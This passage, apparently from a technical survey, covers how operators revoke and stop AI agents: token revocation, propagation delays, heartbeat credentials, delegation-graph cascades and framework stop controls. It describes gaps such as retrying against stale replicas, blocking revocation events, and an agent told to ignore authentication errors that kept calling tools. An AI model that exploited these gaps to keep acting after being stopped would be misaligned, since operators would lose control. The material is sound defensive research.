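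A revoked handle stops working at the next query. Revoking a self-contained token doesn't change the token itself, so the service accepts it until it expires. A common compromise is to give the agent a short-lived access token and a *refresh token*, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Revoking the refresh token prevents the next exchange, but the current access token may still work until it expires. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

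An administrator can therefore revoke an agent and still leave it running. Okta, an identity software company, describes a kill switch for AI agents in which an administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and its authorization server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but the tokens it already has remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them as well.

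OAuth's revocation request is also awkward for this purpose. It lets an application cancel its own token, for example when a user logs out, and the server checks that the token belongs to the application making the request. An engineer who distrusts the agent can't rely on the agent's own software to cancel its token. Parecki (2026) drafts a different request in *Global Token Revocation*, which a security tool can send to the server to revoke all of a user's tokens. That would stop an agent that acts under the user's name, along with anything else that relies on those tokens.

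*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the query for handles. The service sends the token to the server, which replies that it is active or inactive. "Inactive" covers a revoked token, a token that doesn't exist on the server and a token the service has no right to ask about. The server should not give the reason, to avoid disclosing too much to outsiders, so anyone investigating a stopped deployment will have to look for it elsewhere.

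Services may store these replies to save time. If the deployment service reuses an "active" reply for five minutes, the agent can use a revoked token for up to five minutes. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can choose not to store replies. Every tool call then depends on reaching the authorization server, so the service must again choose between failing open and failing closed whenever that server is down.

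### Sending revocations to the services

The authorization server can also send out revocations without waiting for a query. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages for this and covers "human or robotic users". A *session-revoked* event signals that a session has ended. A *token-claims-change* event signals that information in a token, such as the holder's role, is out of date, so a service can reduce access without cutting it off.

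Each event can record both when the change happened and when the sender issued the event. A service can compare the two times to measure how late its information is. In the standard's examples they are 168 seconds apart, but those numbers are only illustrative.

Delivery may add more delay. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) lets a service either receive events as they occur or collect them at intervals, and collecting is the default. A service that collects events once a minute can receive one up to a minute late, even if the network adds no delay.

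Microsoft based a feature of Entra ID, its identity system, on CAEP and made it generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, says that without pushed events the service may take up to an hour to respond when an account is deleted. With pushed events, Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

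Microsoft has also lengthened the tokens under this system to a maximum of 28 hours, from the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Graslie defends the change in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, arguing that an event can cancel the long token at any time, whereas a short token without events keeps working until its next renewal.

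That defense depends on the event arriving. If it doesn't, an agent making ten calls a second could make about a million calls in 28 hours, compared with 54,000 in 90 minutes. Using the longest figure for each case, exposure lasts 15 minutes when the event arrives and 28 hours when it doesn't. The average then stays below 90 minutes as long as fewer than about one event in 22 goes missing. That seems easy to achieve when events are lost only to ordinary faults, but a low average doesn't protect against an attacker who can block the one event that matters.

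According to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), a software identity's access can be revoked within minutes when an administrator disables or deletes the identity. This works only for access to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud data, and only if the software declares that it supports the feature.

### How long cloud permission changes take

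Even a query to the issuer may return an out-of-date answer, because a large cloud provider's issuer is itself a set of replicas. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* describes permission changes as eventually consistent and gives typical delays. Leon measured the delay for API keys in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

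| Change | How long the old permission may last | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud policy edit | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | Google Cloud |
| Google Cloud group membership | Typically several minutes, possibly hours or longer | Google Cloud |
| Deleted Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes, median about 16 | Leon, ten trials |
| Deleted Gemini key of a newer type | About 1 minute | Leon |
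| Deleted Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon |
| Entra ID pushed event | Up to 15 minutes | Microsoft |

Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix", apparently because it considers the delay a known property of the system. Google's service account keys stop working within seconds, so the size of its network can't fully explain the delay. On the deletion screen, Google told users that the deleted key could no longer make requests. Leon recommends treating a deletion as taking 30 minutes.

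During that time, the key worked for some requests and not others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. An attacker can repeat a request until it reaches a server that still accepts the key. An honest agent can do the same by accident, because much software automatically retries failed calls. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 tries have a 64% chance of at least one success. Anything that keeps retrying can therefore use the key for about as long as the most outdated replica accepts it. A company can reduce accidental use by having its agents stop the first time a request is refused for lack of permission.

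Even a delay of a few seconds can have lasting effects. Leon cites Eduard Agavriloae's earlier finding that deleted Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys kept working for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. Whoever deletes a stolen key also has to look for any credentials the thief created with it.

According to Google Cloud, removing somebody from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding them. This slows down an operator who needs to withdraw a grant given through a group. A Google Cloud policy can also deny permissions to a group, so a company could set up a denied group in advance for stopped agents. Adding an agent to that group should usually take effect sooner than removing it from a permitted group, and editing the policy directly should typically be faster than either.

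The same delays also cause wrongful denials. Users of Terra, a biomedical research platform, got errors while Google's permission changes were still spreading. Terra's *Delays in Google IAM permissions propagating* describes a workaround that gives immediate access to people whose email addresses an owner adds directly, but people who get access through a group still have to wait.

### Making silence end the grant

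With a revocation list or a pushed event, a grant stays valid until a message revoking it arrives. A *lease* is a grant that expires unless somebody renews it. An engineer can stop an agent that relies on a lease by preventing the next renewal, without needing to reach the service where the agent is working. But the company has to keep getting renewals through for the agent to keep running.

A short-lived access token is already a lease, and a stream of pushed events can serve as one. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require senders to produce a test event when a service requests one. If the deployment service refused all tokens after a test event failed to arrive, an attacker who blocked the stream would stop the agent instead of keeping it running.

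Suppose the deployment service accepts the agent for T seconds after its lease was last renewed. If an outage or a revocation stops the renewals, the agent can keep working for up to T more seconds. The service receives nothing in either case, so it can't give the agent longer in an outage without also giving it longer after a revocation. While the network is working, a pushed revocation event can stop the agent sooner, and the lease still sets the limit if the event is lost.

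A lease also fails to stop an agent if the replica that renews it has no record of the revocation. C still holds the ten o'clock approval of build 42, so an agent that renews its token at C could continue for as long as the partition lasts. To prevent this, C needs its own lease, which allows it to issue renewals for only S seconds after its last contact with A and B. If each renewal lasts T seconds, the agent must stop within S + T seconds of that contact. If a company promises to stop an agent within a minute, S + T can't exceed 60.

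### How much an agent can do before it stops

Keeping a revoked permission for a minute matters more for an agent than for a person, because an agent may make thousands of calls in that time. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Vladyslav Parakhin therefore measures the damage in unauthorized operations. Let v be the number of operations the agent performs per unit of time.

If an agent performs operations at rate v and its credential expires after a lifetime T, the worst case is a revocation just after issue, which lets the agent perform v × T more operations. If the authority sends out a revocation that takes time d to arrive, the agent can perform v × d operations in the meantime. If the credential is instead limited to n uses, the agent has to request another after n operations, and the authority refuses if somebody has revoked the permission. After a revocation, the agent can therefore perform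 at most n operations, or n − k if it has already used the credential k times, however fast it works.

Parakhin simulated a sales agent performing 100 operations per *tick*, the simulator's unit of time:

| How the credential ends | Upper bound | Calculation | Unauthorized operations in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | v × T | 100 × 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Message from the authority | v × d | 100 × 5 ticks | 500 |
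| Limited number of uses | n | 50 | 50 |

The exact match is a check on the arithmetic and the program. It was almost certain because the agent worked at a constant rate and every message took the stated time. The simulation doesn't show how often a real revocation would arrive late or not at all. The comparison does show how badly the usual methods suit a fast agent. A message would have to arrive within half a tick to do as well as the 50-use limit here.

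The advantage disappeared when Parakhin simulated a bank with ten slower agents, each with a 50% chance of acting in any tick. Sending out the revocation allowed an average of 14.9 unauthorized operations, expiry allowed 29.9, and a limit of 60 uses allowed 32.3. Expiry benefited from the timing, because the revocation came only 20 ticks before the credentials ran out, whereas in the sales scenario it came at the start, 60 ticks before.

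A use limit also sets no deadline. An agent that uses its token ten times out of an allowed 50 and then sits idle for a month can still use it 40 more times. Adding an expiry time gives a bound of n or v × T, whichever is smaller, so a company has little reason to use one limit without the other.

The overhead of a use limit depends on whether we measure it in operations or time. With n = 50, the agent renews its credential once every 50 operations, which Parakhin describes as an overhead of 2%. But the sales agent completes 50 operations in half a tick, and Parakhin assumes that a renewal takes one tick. If the agent waits for each renewal, it completes 50 operations every 1.5 ticks, a third of its former speed. It could avoid the wait by renewing early, but it might then hold two sets of 50 uses when the revocation comes, which doubles the bound.

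In the simulator the agent counts its own uses, but a real service couldn't trust a compromised agent to do that. If A, B and C each counted separately during a partition, the agent could get 50 uses from each of them, or 150 in all. Splitting the 50 uses among the three machines in advance would restore the limit, although the agent might run out at one machine while it had uses left at another. Parakhin assumes a consistent authority and leaves the case of a divided one to future work.

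*The Bureaucracy of Speed* states two further limitations of the bound. It applies to each capability separately, so an agent with 20 capabilities of 50 uses each could perform 1,000 unauthorized operations. It also restricts only the number of operations, not the harm they do, so a compromised agent could choose the 50 most damaging ones. Deploying build 42 takes only one operation, so even a single-use credential would allow it if the agent already holds that credential when the engineer objects.

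### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Agents that start other agents make revocation harder. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software and then begins to produce insecure patches. The operator shuts the assistant down, but the sub-agents have tokens that last an hour, and they carry on. Deochake calls them *zombie agents* and proposes a lease that the parent agent must keep renewing:

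1. The parent derives a key for each child and issues a credential tied to the parent's own public key. Each service stores a copy of that public key.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a *heartbeat*, a short message containing the number of the current ten-second period, and sends it to its children.
3. When a child calls a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with a recent heartbeat.
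4. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the credential belongs to that parent and that the child signed the reply.

The service needs only its clock and the stored public key for these checks, so it can still run them during a partition. To pass them, a thief needs both the child's key and a recent heartbeat. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old reply.

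After the parent stops, its children can continue for at most

W + h + ε,

where W is the oldest heartbeat age the service accepts, h is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the clock error. With W = 30 seconds, h = 10 seconds and accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds. The extra interval comes from counting in whole periods. Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 10:07:00 and the operator stops it immediately. The service accepts heartbeats up to three periods old, so it accepts this one throughout the period that starts at 10:07:30, and refuses it from 10:07:40.

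If the service's clock runs slow, an agent can keep using a revoked token for longer. When the clock ran 30 seconds slow, the measured window grew to 70 seconds. A fast clock shortens the window but makes the service more likely to refuse legitimate agents.

In the largest test of a hierarchy, Deochake stopped the root of a four-level tree of 49 agents. The other 48 all lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. In two stress tests with an eight-second limit, refusals were recorded at 8.16 and 9.04 seconds. A late refusal doesn't prove that a service accepted anything after the limit, but an operator should allow a small margin.

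In another test, five agents made tool calls continuously. After the parent stopped, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and the tokens were still valid for another 3,555 seconds. Both groups made about four calls a second, so by Parakhin's formula the one-hour tokens would have allowed roughly 14,000 calls. Deochake's headline figure of a 90-fold reduction is also relative to one-hour tokens, but the reduction is 7.5-fold relative to five-minute certificates.

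Because the service does the checking, the agent's cooperation doesn't matter. Deochake instructed one agent to ignore authentication errors and continue. With only a safety filter inside its software, the agent made 20 tool calls after the revocation. With heartbeats, it tried 10 calls after the window had closed, and the service refused them all.

### When heartbeats stop for the wrong reason

A child also loses access if its parent is working normally but the heartbeats don't arrive. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 periods and counted these wrongful denials. Services refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts when the network lost 10% of heartbeats, and 1.24% when it lost 30%. At 10% loss, shortening W from 30 seconds to 10 raised the refusal rate from 0.15% to 1.11%.

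Deochake attributes the low rates to the need to miss four heartbeats in a row. At 10% loss the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, so most of the 0.15% must have another cause, probably new children still waiting for their first heartbeat. If each child makes one attempt per period, we would expect about 11 such refusals in 10,000 attempts, or 0.11%. Sending a heartbeat with each new credential would then prevent most of them.

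These rates assume that each heartbeat is lost independently, which isn't true during a partition. In a separate simulation, agents passed heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded them to three others, services refused 10.84% of attempts no matter how few messages the network lost, because about 11% of the agents had no route from the parent. The refusal rate fell to zero when each agent forwarded them to five others.

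When a network partition cuts child agents off from heartbeats, they all stop within 40 seconds. The service cannot distinguish a parent that has lost its connection from one the operator has shut down. Deochake considers refusal the right default where a rogue agent could do irreversible harm, but calls such a freeze unacceptable for mission-critical work.

One of Deochake's remedies is a *grace period* of g extra intervals, which changes the limit to

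W + h + ε + g × h.

With g = 3, the 40 seconds become 70. Deochake lists this among measures that reduce wrongful denials "without weakening safety", but under the formula, a revoked agent gets the same extra time as a disconnected one. Similarly, if a parent signs and hands out an hour's worth of heartbeats in advance, its children can survive an hour's outage, but they can also continue for about an hour after the operator stops the parent.

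Sending each heartbeat by two separate routes is a better remedy, because it makes renewals more likely to arrive without extending how long an agent can keep acting when they don't. At 10% message loss in the simulation, adding a second route reduced wrongful denials from 0.15% to 0.01%. The second route helps only if the same fault is unlikely to cut both.

Heartbeats offer no such protection if a thief copies the parent's signing key. The thief can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, and the only way to make services stop accepting them is to tell every service to reject the key. This again requires a revocation list, which a partition can block. Deochake would keep the key in a *secure enclave*, hardware that signs messages without releasing the key. This prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the parent's software might still be able to request signatures until somebody shuts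 the machine down.

Stopping one child while its siblings continue is also less reliable than it appears. In Deochake's method, the parent stops sending heartbeats to that child. But every child receives the same heartbeat, and the service doesn't check which child the parent sent it to, so the excluded child can continue if it gets a copy from a sibling. This may happen automatically in a network where agents forward heartbeats to one another. The parent could instead sign a separate heartbeat naming each child, and the service could check the name. At the 0.052 milliseconds Deochake measured per heartbeat, signing for 1,000 children would take about 0.05 seconds in every ten seconds.

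## Who loses authority when one delegation is withdrawn?

In Deochake's heartbeat scheme, when a parent agent stops, every agent below it stops too. That is right if each agent has only one parent, but an agent may have several. Suppose the company's release agent and patch agent both hand work to the same deployment agent. If the company withdraws the release agent's delegation, the patch agent's delegation is still in place, and the system has to decide whether the deployment agent may continue.

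A *delegation graph* records who has passed authority to whom. Each agent is a node, and each delegation is an *edge* from a parent to a child. A *root*, here the company, is a party whose authority doesn't depend on anyone else in the graph. Under *any-parent authority*, an agent is authorized as long as at least one unbroken chain of delegations connects it to a root.

When a delegation is withdrawn, the choice between wrongful grants and wrongful denials becomes a choice about how many agents to stop. *Over-revocation* stops agents that still have authority, and *under-revocation* leaves agents running after they have lost it. Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that people must be able to revoke a delegation at any point in a chain, and finds no widely deployed system that fully provides this for agents.

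### Stopping too many agents or too few

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) shows each error with a small graph. In the first, the company delegates to a release agent and a patch agent. Both delegate to a deployment agent, which delegates to a monitoring agent. The second is a single chain from the company to the release agent, then the deployment agent, and then a hosting agent that another organization runs. In both, the company withdraws the release agent's delegation to the deployment agent.

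| How the system responds | Agents stopped in the shared graph | Agents stopped in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under any-parent authority | None | Deployment, hosting |
| Cascade to everything below the edge | Deployment, monitoring | Deployment, hosting |
| Cascade within the company only | Deployment, monitoring | Deployment |

The full cascade disables two agents that the patch agent still authorizes. The company-only cascade does not disable the hosting agent, whose authority all came from the withdrawn delegation.

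To find the correct set, let G be the graph, e the withdrawn edge and reach(G) the set of agents that a chain connects to a root. The agents that lose authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

or those that a root can reach before the system removes the edge but not after. An agent is in this set exactly when every chain from a root to it uses e. If even one chain avoids e, that chain survives and so does the agent's authority.

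Computing the set takes two searches of the graph. With 2,000 agents, Liu and colleagues' program needed about two milliseconds. It took nearly half a second to check the signatures that prove the result, but a service does this once per batch of revocations, not at every tool call.

The rule resembles one in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976), which describes permissions for System R, an early IBM database. The system has to trace a user's remaining grants back to the table's creator, not just count them. Suppose Ana creates a table and gives Ben access, Ben passes it to Cara, and Cara grants it back to Ben. If Ana revokes Ben's access, he still holds a grant from Cara, but hers came from him, so neither of them has a grant that traces back to Ana.

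System R's rule also depends on when each grant was made. Suppose Ben gives Mia permission to delete rows at time 20, Mia passes it to Noor at time 25, and Carl gives Mia the same permission at time 30. If Ben revokes his grant at time 35, Mia keeps the permission through Carl, but Noor loses it. System R treats a revoked grant as though it had never existed, and without Ben's grant Mia had nothing to pass on at time 25. The reachability rule would let Noor keep the permission, because a chain of grants still runs from Carl through Mia to Noor.

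Unlike reachability, System R's stricter rule requires a reliable order of grants, which replicas may not have after a partition.

### Why the reason for a revocation matters

Even when a system correctly works out who loses authority, the result may not be what the person revoking wants. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) compares an employee who moves to another job with one who has abused his access. The people authorized by the first employee should probably keep their permissions, while those authorized by the second should probably lose them.

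They describe an earlier classification by Hagström and colleagues, which involves three choices:

- A *local* revocation affects only the person named, and the revoker reissues any grants that person made. A *global* one also removes grants that depended on that person.
- A *weak* revocation leaves grants from other parents alone. A *strong* one also removes them if those parents' own authority depends on the revoker.
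- A *delete* erases the grant, while a *negative* suspends it so that somebody can restore it later.

These give eight kinds of revocation. The set that Liu and colleagues compute corresponds to a weak global delete, which suits a company ending one working relationship. If the engineer suspects that somebody has taken over the deployment agent, she needs to revoke all of that agent's authority, whoever granted it. Withdrawing only the release agent's delegation would leave the deployment agent running under the patch agent's delegation.

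Griffiths and Wade point out that someone who revokes a grant can't predict the effect without seeing the recipient's other grants. Before an engineer confirms a revocation, the command could therefore list which agents will stop and which will continue.

### Why replicas must combine revocations before computing the result

Now suppose the company withdraws both parents' delegations to the deployment agent during a partition. Replica A receives only the revocation of the release agent's delegation, and replica B receives only the revocation of the patch agent's. Each replica removes that one edge from the old graph.

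A still shows the deployment agent with authority through the patch agent, and B still shows it with authority through the release agent, so each computes an empty list of agents to stop. If they exchange only these lists, the combined list is also empty, and the deployment agent keeps running with no parent left.

The replicas need to combine the revocations first. For a set R of withdrawn edges,

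T(R, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R).

With both edges in R, this set contains the deployment agent and the monitoring agent.

Combining the results of separate revocation searches can leave some agents with authority they should lose, but it never removes authority an agent should keep. Removing another edge from the delegation graph never makes an agent reachable, so any agent that loses authority through one revocation also loses it when both apply. A single machine that handles the revocations in turn avoids the error if it updates the graph after the first, because the second search then finds no remaining chain to those agents.

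A replica can't work out who loses authority after a revocation from just a list of who currently has it. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) compares two histories. In the first, an organization authorizes agent 1, which authorizes agent 2. In the second, the organization has also authorized agent 2 directly. Both agents have authority in both histories, and the record of who can reach whom is the same. But if the organization revokes agent 1's authority, agent 2 loses its own only in the first history.

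Choi and colleagues prove that, with N agents below the root, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) such histories can look the same now but require different answers later. For ten agents, that is about 35 trillion histories. Telling them apart takes little storage, since an ideal encoding of every possible edge among 1,000 agents takes about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, per permission. Signed records would take more, but storage is still not a good reason to discard the graph.

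Leaving this record to a language model is riskier. Choi and colleagues had two models update a limited memory as grants and revocations arrived, then tested them on 96 pairs of cases with opposite correct answers. One model got both answers right in 57 pairs when using its own memory and in 94 when given the exact records. The other model's scores were 61 and 88.

A company could avoid shared authority by giving each agent only one parent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies this rule to successive versions of an agent's software. Revoking one version's authority disables all its descendants, unless an independent root authorizes them again. This cascade is correct when each agent has only one parent, but two teams that want to share a deployment agent have to run separate copies or route their requests through one parent.

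### What the tests can show

Liu and colleagues tested their method on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting AI agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations. An agent had more than one parent in 13 of the 25 combinations, and organizations shared an agent in eight.

They then withdrew one delegation in each of 320 cases where the agent had another parent. In every case, the reachability rule preserved the shared agent and a full cascade stopped it. This result follows from the definitions, because a cascade always stops the child of a withdrawn delegation, and the reachability rule always preserves an agent that has another valid parent. The test does show that the software can record the delegations in a running workflow and compute the right answer. Since the 20 repeats were designed to behave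 identically, the 320 cases probably represent about 16 different situations.

Across 1,960 withdrawals in the same traces, the full cascade stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade within one organization did so in 49%. These figures depend on the workflows the researchers chose, so they don't show how often a company would see either error.

In one family of random graphs, a full cascade wrongly stopped an average of 5.9 agents when there were 100 agents and few connections, and 79.7 when there were 2,000 agents and more connections. For simultaneous revocations, the researchers sampled 39,991 sets of two to four edges leading to the same agent. Combining results computed separately for each revocation missed at least one agent in an average of 21.25% of cases, and up to five agents at worst. The researchers deliberately chose agents with several parents, so the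 percentage measures how often this shortcut fails in difficult cases.

Evidence from existing software is more limited. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a node with several parents. But the arrows in these graphs show which step can follow which, and a step doesn't necessarily pass any authority to the next one.

### What happens when part of the graph is missing

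The formula gives the right answer for the records a replica has. If the company withdraws both delegations and C receives only one of the revocations, C still finds a chain and makes a wrongful grant, as it could with build 42.

Now suppose that C has received the company's withdrawal of the release agent's delegation but not the patch agent's new delegation. C finds no chain and stops the deployment and monitoring agents, although both still have authority. A copy can therefore stop too many agents if it is missing a grant, as well as leave too many running if it is missing a revocation.

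Neither answer from C is final, since a later revocation can change a "yes" to a "no" and a later grant can do the reverse. A company could rule out later grants by fixing all the delegations for a task before it starts. A replica that holds the complete set can then treat a "no" as final for that task, because revocations can only remove authority.

Records may also be missing because somebody hid them. *Non-interference analysis of delegation subterfuge in distributed authorization systems* considers attackers who conceal delegation certificates or insert new ones, so that a person delegating authority misjudges the state of the graph. Liu and colleagues guard against concealment by having the issuer of a revocation send a proof with these parts:

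1. A signed roster lists every agent that had authority before the revocations.
2. For each agent that keeps its authority, the proof gives an unrevoked chain from a root.
3. For each agent that loses it, the agent's organization signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted. Every unrevoked delegation on that list must come from another agent that is also losing authority.
4. The agents that keep authority and those that lose it must together make up the whole roster, with no overlap.

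If someone leaves out the patch agent's delegation to make the deployment agent look unauthorized, the proof no longer matches the signed list. The verifier rejected all 260 such omissions in the LangGraph tests.

A proof can be out of date even if it was produced honestly. If C has yesterday's roster and lists, today's delegation is missing from all of them, but the proof still passes. Liu and colleagues claim exact results only for the records a verifier has received, and leave timely delivery of records to another system.

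### When one parent is not enough

So far, any one parent has been able to authorize the deployment agent. For risky actions, a company may require *all-parent authority*, where every designated parent must approve, or *threshold authority*, where at least k of n must approve. *Declarative Reconfigurable Trust Management* (2009) gives the example of a bank that accepts a customer's credit if at least three credit bureaus do. It also allows weighted thresholds, so a more reliable bureau counts for more.

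Zhu and Wang represent these policies by listing the *minimal sufficient sets*, the smallest groups of roots whose authority is enough for a piece of work. The same notation works for parents. Here is how it applies if a rollback agent joins the release and patch agents as a third parent:

| Policy | Minimal sufficient sets | After one parent withdraws | After two withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any parent | {release}, {patch}, {rollback} | Active | Active |
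| Two of three | {release, patch}, {release, rollback}, {patch, rollback} | Active | Stopped |
| All parents | {release, patch, rollback} | Stopped | Stopped |

Two simpler methods fail here. If the system treats every listed parent as necessary, it stops work that another sufficient set of parents still supports. If it treats any one parent as enough, it accepts a single approval where the policy requires two or three.

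An agent that starts with n approvals and needs k of them loses its authority at the (n − k + 1)th withdrawal. When k is less than n, replicas that each process one revocation separately will miss this loss, because no single withdrawal causes it. If every agent in the graph needs approval from all its parents, each withdrawal is enough to stop everything below it, so both the full cascade and combining the replicas' separate results are correct.

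The reachability formula doesn't cover these policies, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also loses some of the information the policies need. If the system deletes the release agent's edge and then checks whether all remaining parents approve, the check passes. The record has to show that the release agent's approval is still required, even after the company withdraws that approval.

Checking an approval threshold only once causes a similar problem. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds agent delegation to permission systems like OpenFGA. Those systems' basic rules can't count approvals, so the paper suggests having a trusted component check the threshold before adding a delegation to the graph. If an approver later withdraws, the delegation stays in the graph until something removes it, so the component would have to monitor withdrawals and recount the approvals.

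Requiring more approvals can also make an outdated replica more likely to be wrong. Suppose all three parents have approved, and C is missing one record. Under the all-parent rule, C wrongly grants permission if the missing record is a later withdrawal, and wrongly denies it if the missing record is one of the original approvals. Under the two-of-three rule, C is correct in both cases. But that rule also means that no parent can stop the agent alone, which makes the engineer's separate right to stop the agent more important.

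## Does revoking permission stop work already under way?

Suppose the engineer has that right and revokes permission for build 42. A deployment that the agent queued earlier can still go live, even after the revocation reaches A, B and C, because nothing requires the queue to check permission again.

Revoking permission can stop an action already under way only if the revocation arrives before the *commit point*, the last moment at which a service can still withhold the action's effect. For an email, this is when the mail server hands it off for delivery. The system must also check for a revocation at that point.

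Programmers call this mistake a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on what it found earlier. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in agents with a benchmark of 66 tasks. In a typical attack, somebody swaps a configuration file after the agent has checked it. They combined three defenses, which were rewriting the prompt, monitoring for changes, and merging the check and the use into a single tool, but this cut the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, which can click on a page that has changed since they planned the click.

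Watching the file or the page for changes wouldn't help the engineer, because her revocation doesn't change build 42. A service that compares versions before deploying will find no difference.

### What the stop controls in agent software stop

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps. Many frameworks let a person approve or reject an action, cancel a run or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks to see whether these controls stop actions from taking effect.

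Khan judges the frameworks against four expectations: no action that the control covers takes effect between a pause and the decision; a rejected action never happens; resuming a run doesn't repeat an action; and nothing more from a run takes effect after a cancellation or timeout. The frameworks' makers don't formally promise any of these. Khan infers them from the controls' names, the documentation and common advice to developers, and describes the failures as mismatches with what operators expect, leaving open whether they are bugs.

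The tests needed no language model. Khan wrote small, fixed programs that logged each action at its commit point:

| Framework | Can an action run while a person decides? | Does resuming repeat an action? | Can cancelled work still take effect? | Can timed-out work still take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
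| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

The first column also gives the results for rejection. Suppose the agent plans two actions in one step: deploying build 42, which needs approval, and emailing customers that it is live. The framework pauses the branch that contains the approval request, but the other branch continues and sends the email. The reviewer then rejects the deployment. A faster reviewer couldn't have stopped the email, because it goes out before the framework lets anyone respond to the request.

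When Khan ran 1,000 random workflows through LangGraph, approval requests held back only the actions that depended on them. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as a request took effect during the pause, while none of the 363 dependent actions did. A developer can therefore avoid the problem by placing the request ahead of every action it should cover, although fewer actions can then run at once.

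Cancellation failed mainly when a tool was running in a separate thread. The framework reported that the run had stopped, but the thread finished its work anyway. Python tools written to be interruptible stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, even interruptible tools kept running.

The frameworks differed most on timeouts. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, let the action take effect and only then reported the timeout. The OpenAI SDK doesn't let developers set its built-in time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so they learn of the problem before the agent runs.

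Khan tested whether real models trigger the approval failure by running four of them on LangGraph, 300 times each. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. These figures measure how often each model proposed the risky combination of actions. Whenever a model proposed it, the failure followed, because Khan's workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another.

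Khan had also chosen the three tasks because they tended to produce that combination. On τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude proposed 71 batches of tool calls that included an action needing approval, and none also contained a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions in nine of its 52 batches. When Khan gave it tasks that called for two consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying people, it proposed both at once in all 500 runs. The danger therefore depends heavily on the task, and a company whose agent deploys software and announces the release has more reason to worry than the τ-bench results suggest.

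### One gate for every action

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before a tool carries it out. It identifies an action by its run and by a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action, and it applies four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until somebody decides.
- It refuses a rejected action every time the agent submits it again.
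- It releases each action only once.
- After a cancellation, it refuses everything else from that run, including late requests from leftover threads.

SoundGate would also hold the customer email if the company had marked it as needing approval. Other work, such as reading a database, could continue. In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure seen in the six frameworks, and the number of live runs with an action during the pause fell from 215 to zero. In a trial on τ-bench, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

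Checking a formal model of SoundGate uncovered a fault in its records. If somebody rejected an action that SoundGate had already released, the log showed the action as both released and rejected. An engineer reading it might have believed she had stopped a deployment that went ahead. SoundGate now refuses such late decisions.

The gate controls only the tools that developers connect to it. Any tool they forget runs without a permission check. Khan reduces this risk by having the operating system block a tool's network traffic to anywhere except the gate, so a forgotten tool stops working. Changes to shared files need a separate restriction.

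A release from SoundGate can also go out of date. If the engineer cancels the run just after the gate releases the deployment, the tool still sends it. To close this last gap, the deployment service itself must check for the cancellation.

### Checking permission as part of the action

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorization*. The service that makes a change permanent checks the permission and makes the change as one indivisible operation, for example in a single database transaction. A revocation then comes either before the whole operation, and stops it, or after it. For build 42, the service would require:

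- an approval of this deployment that nobody has revoked;
- the facts behind the approval, such as the contents of the build, to be unchanged;
- any earlier steps, such as tests, to be complete;
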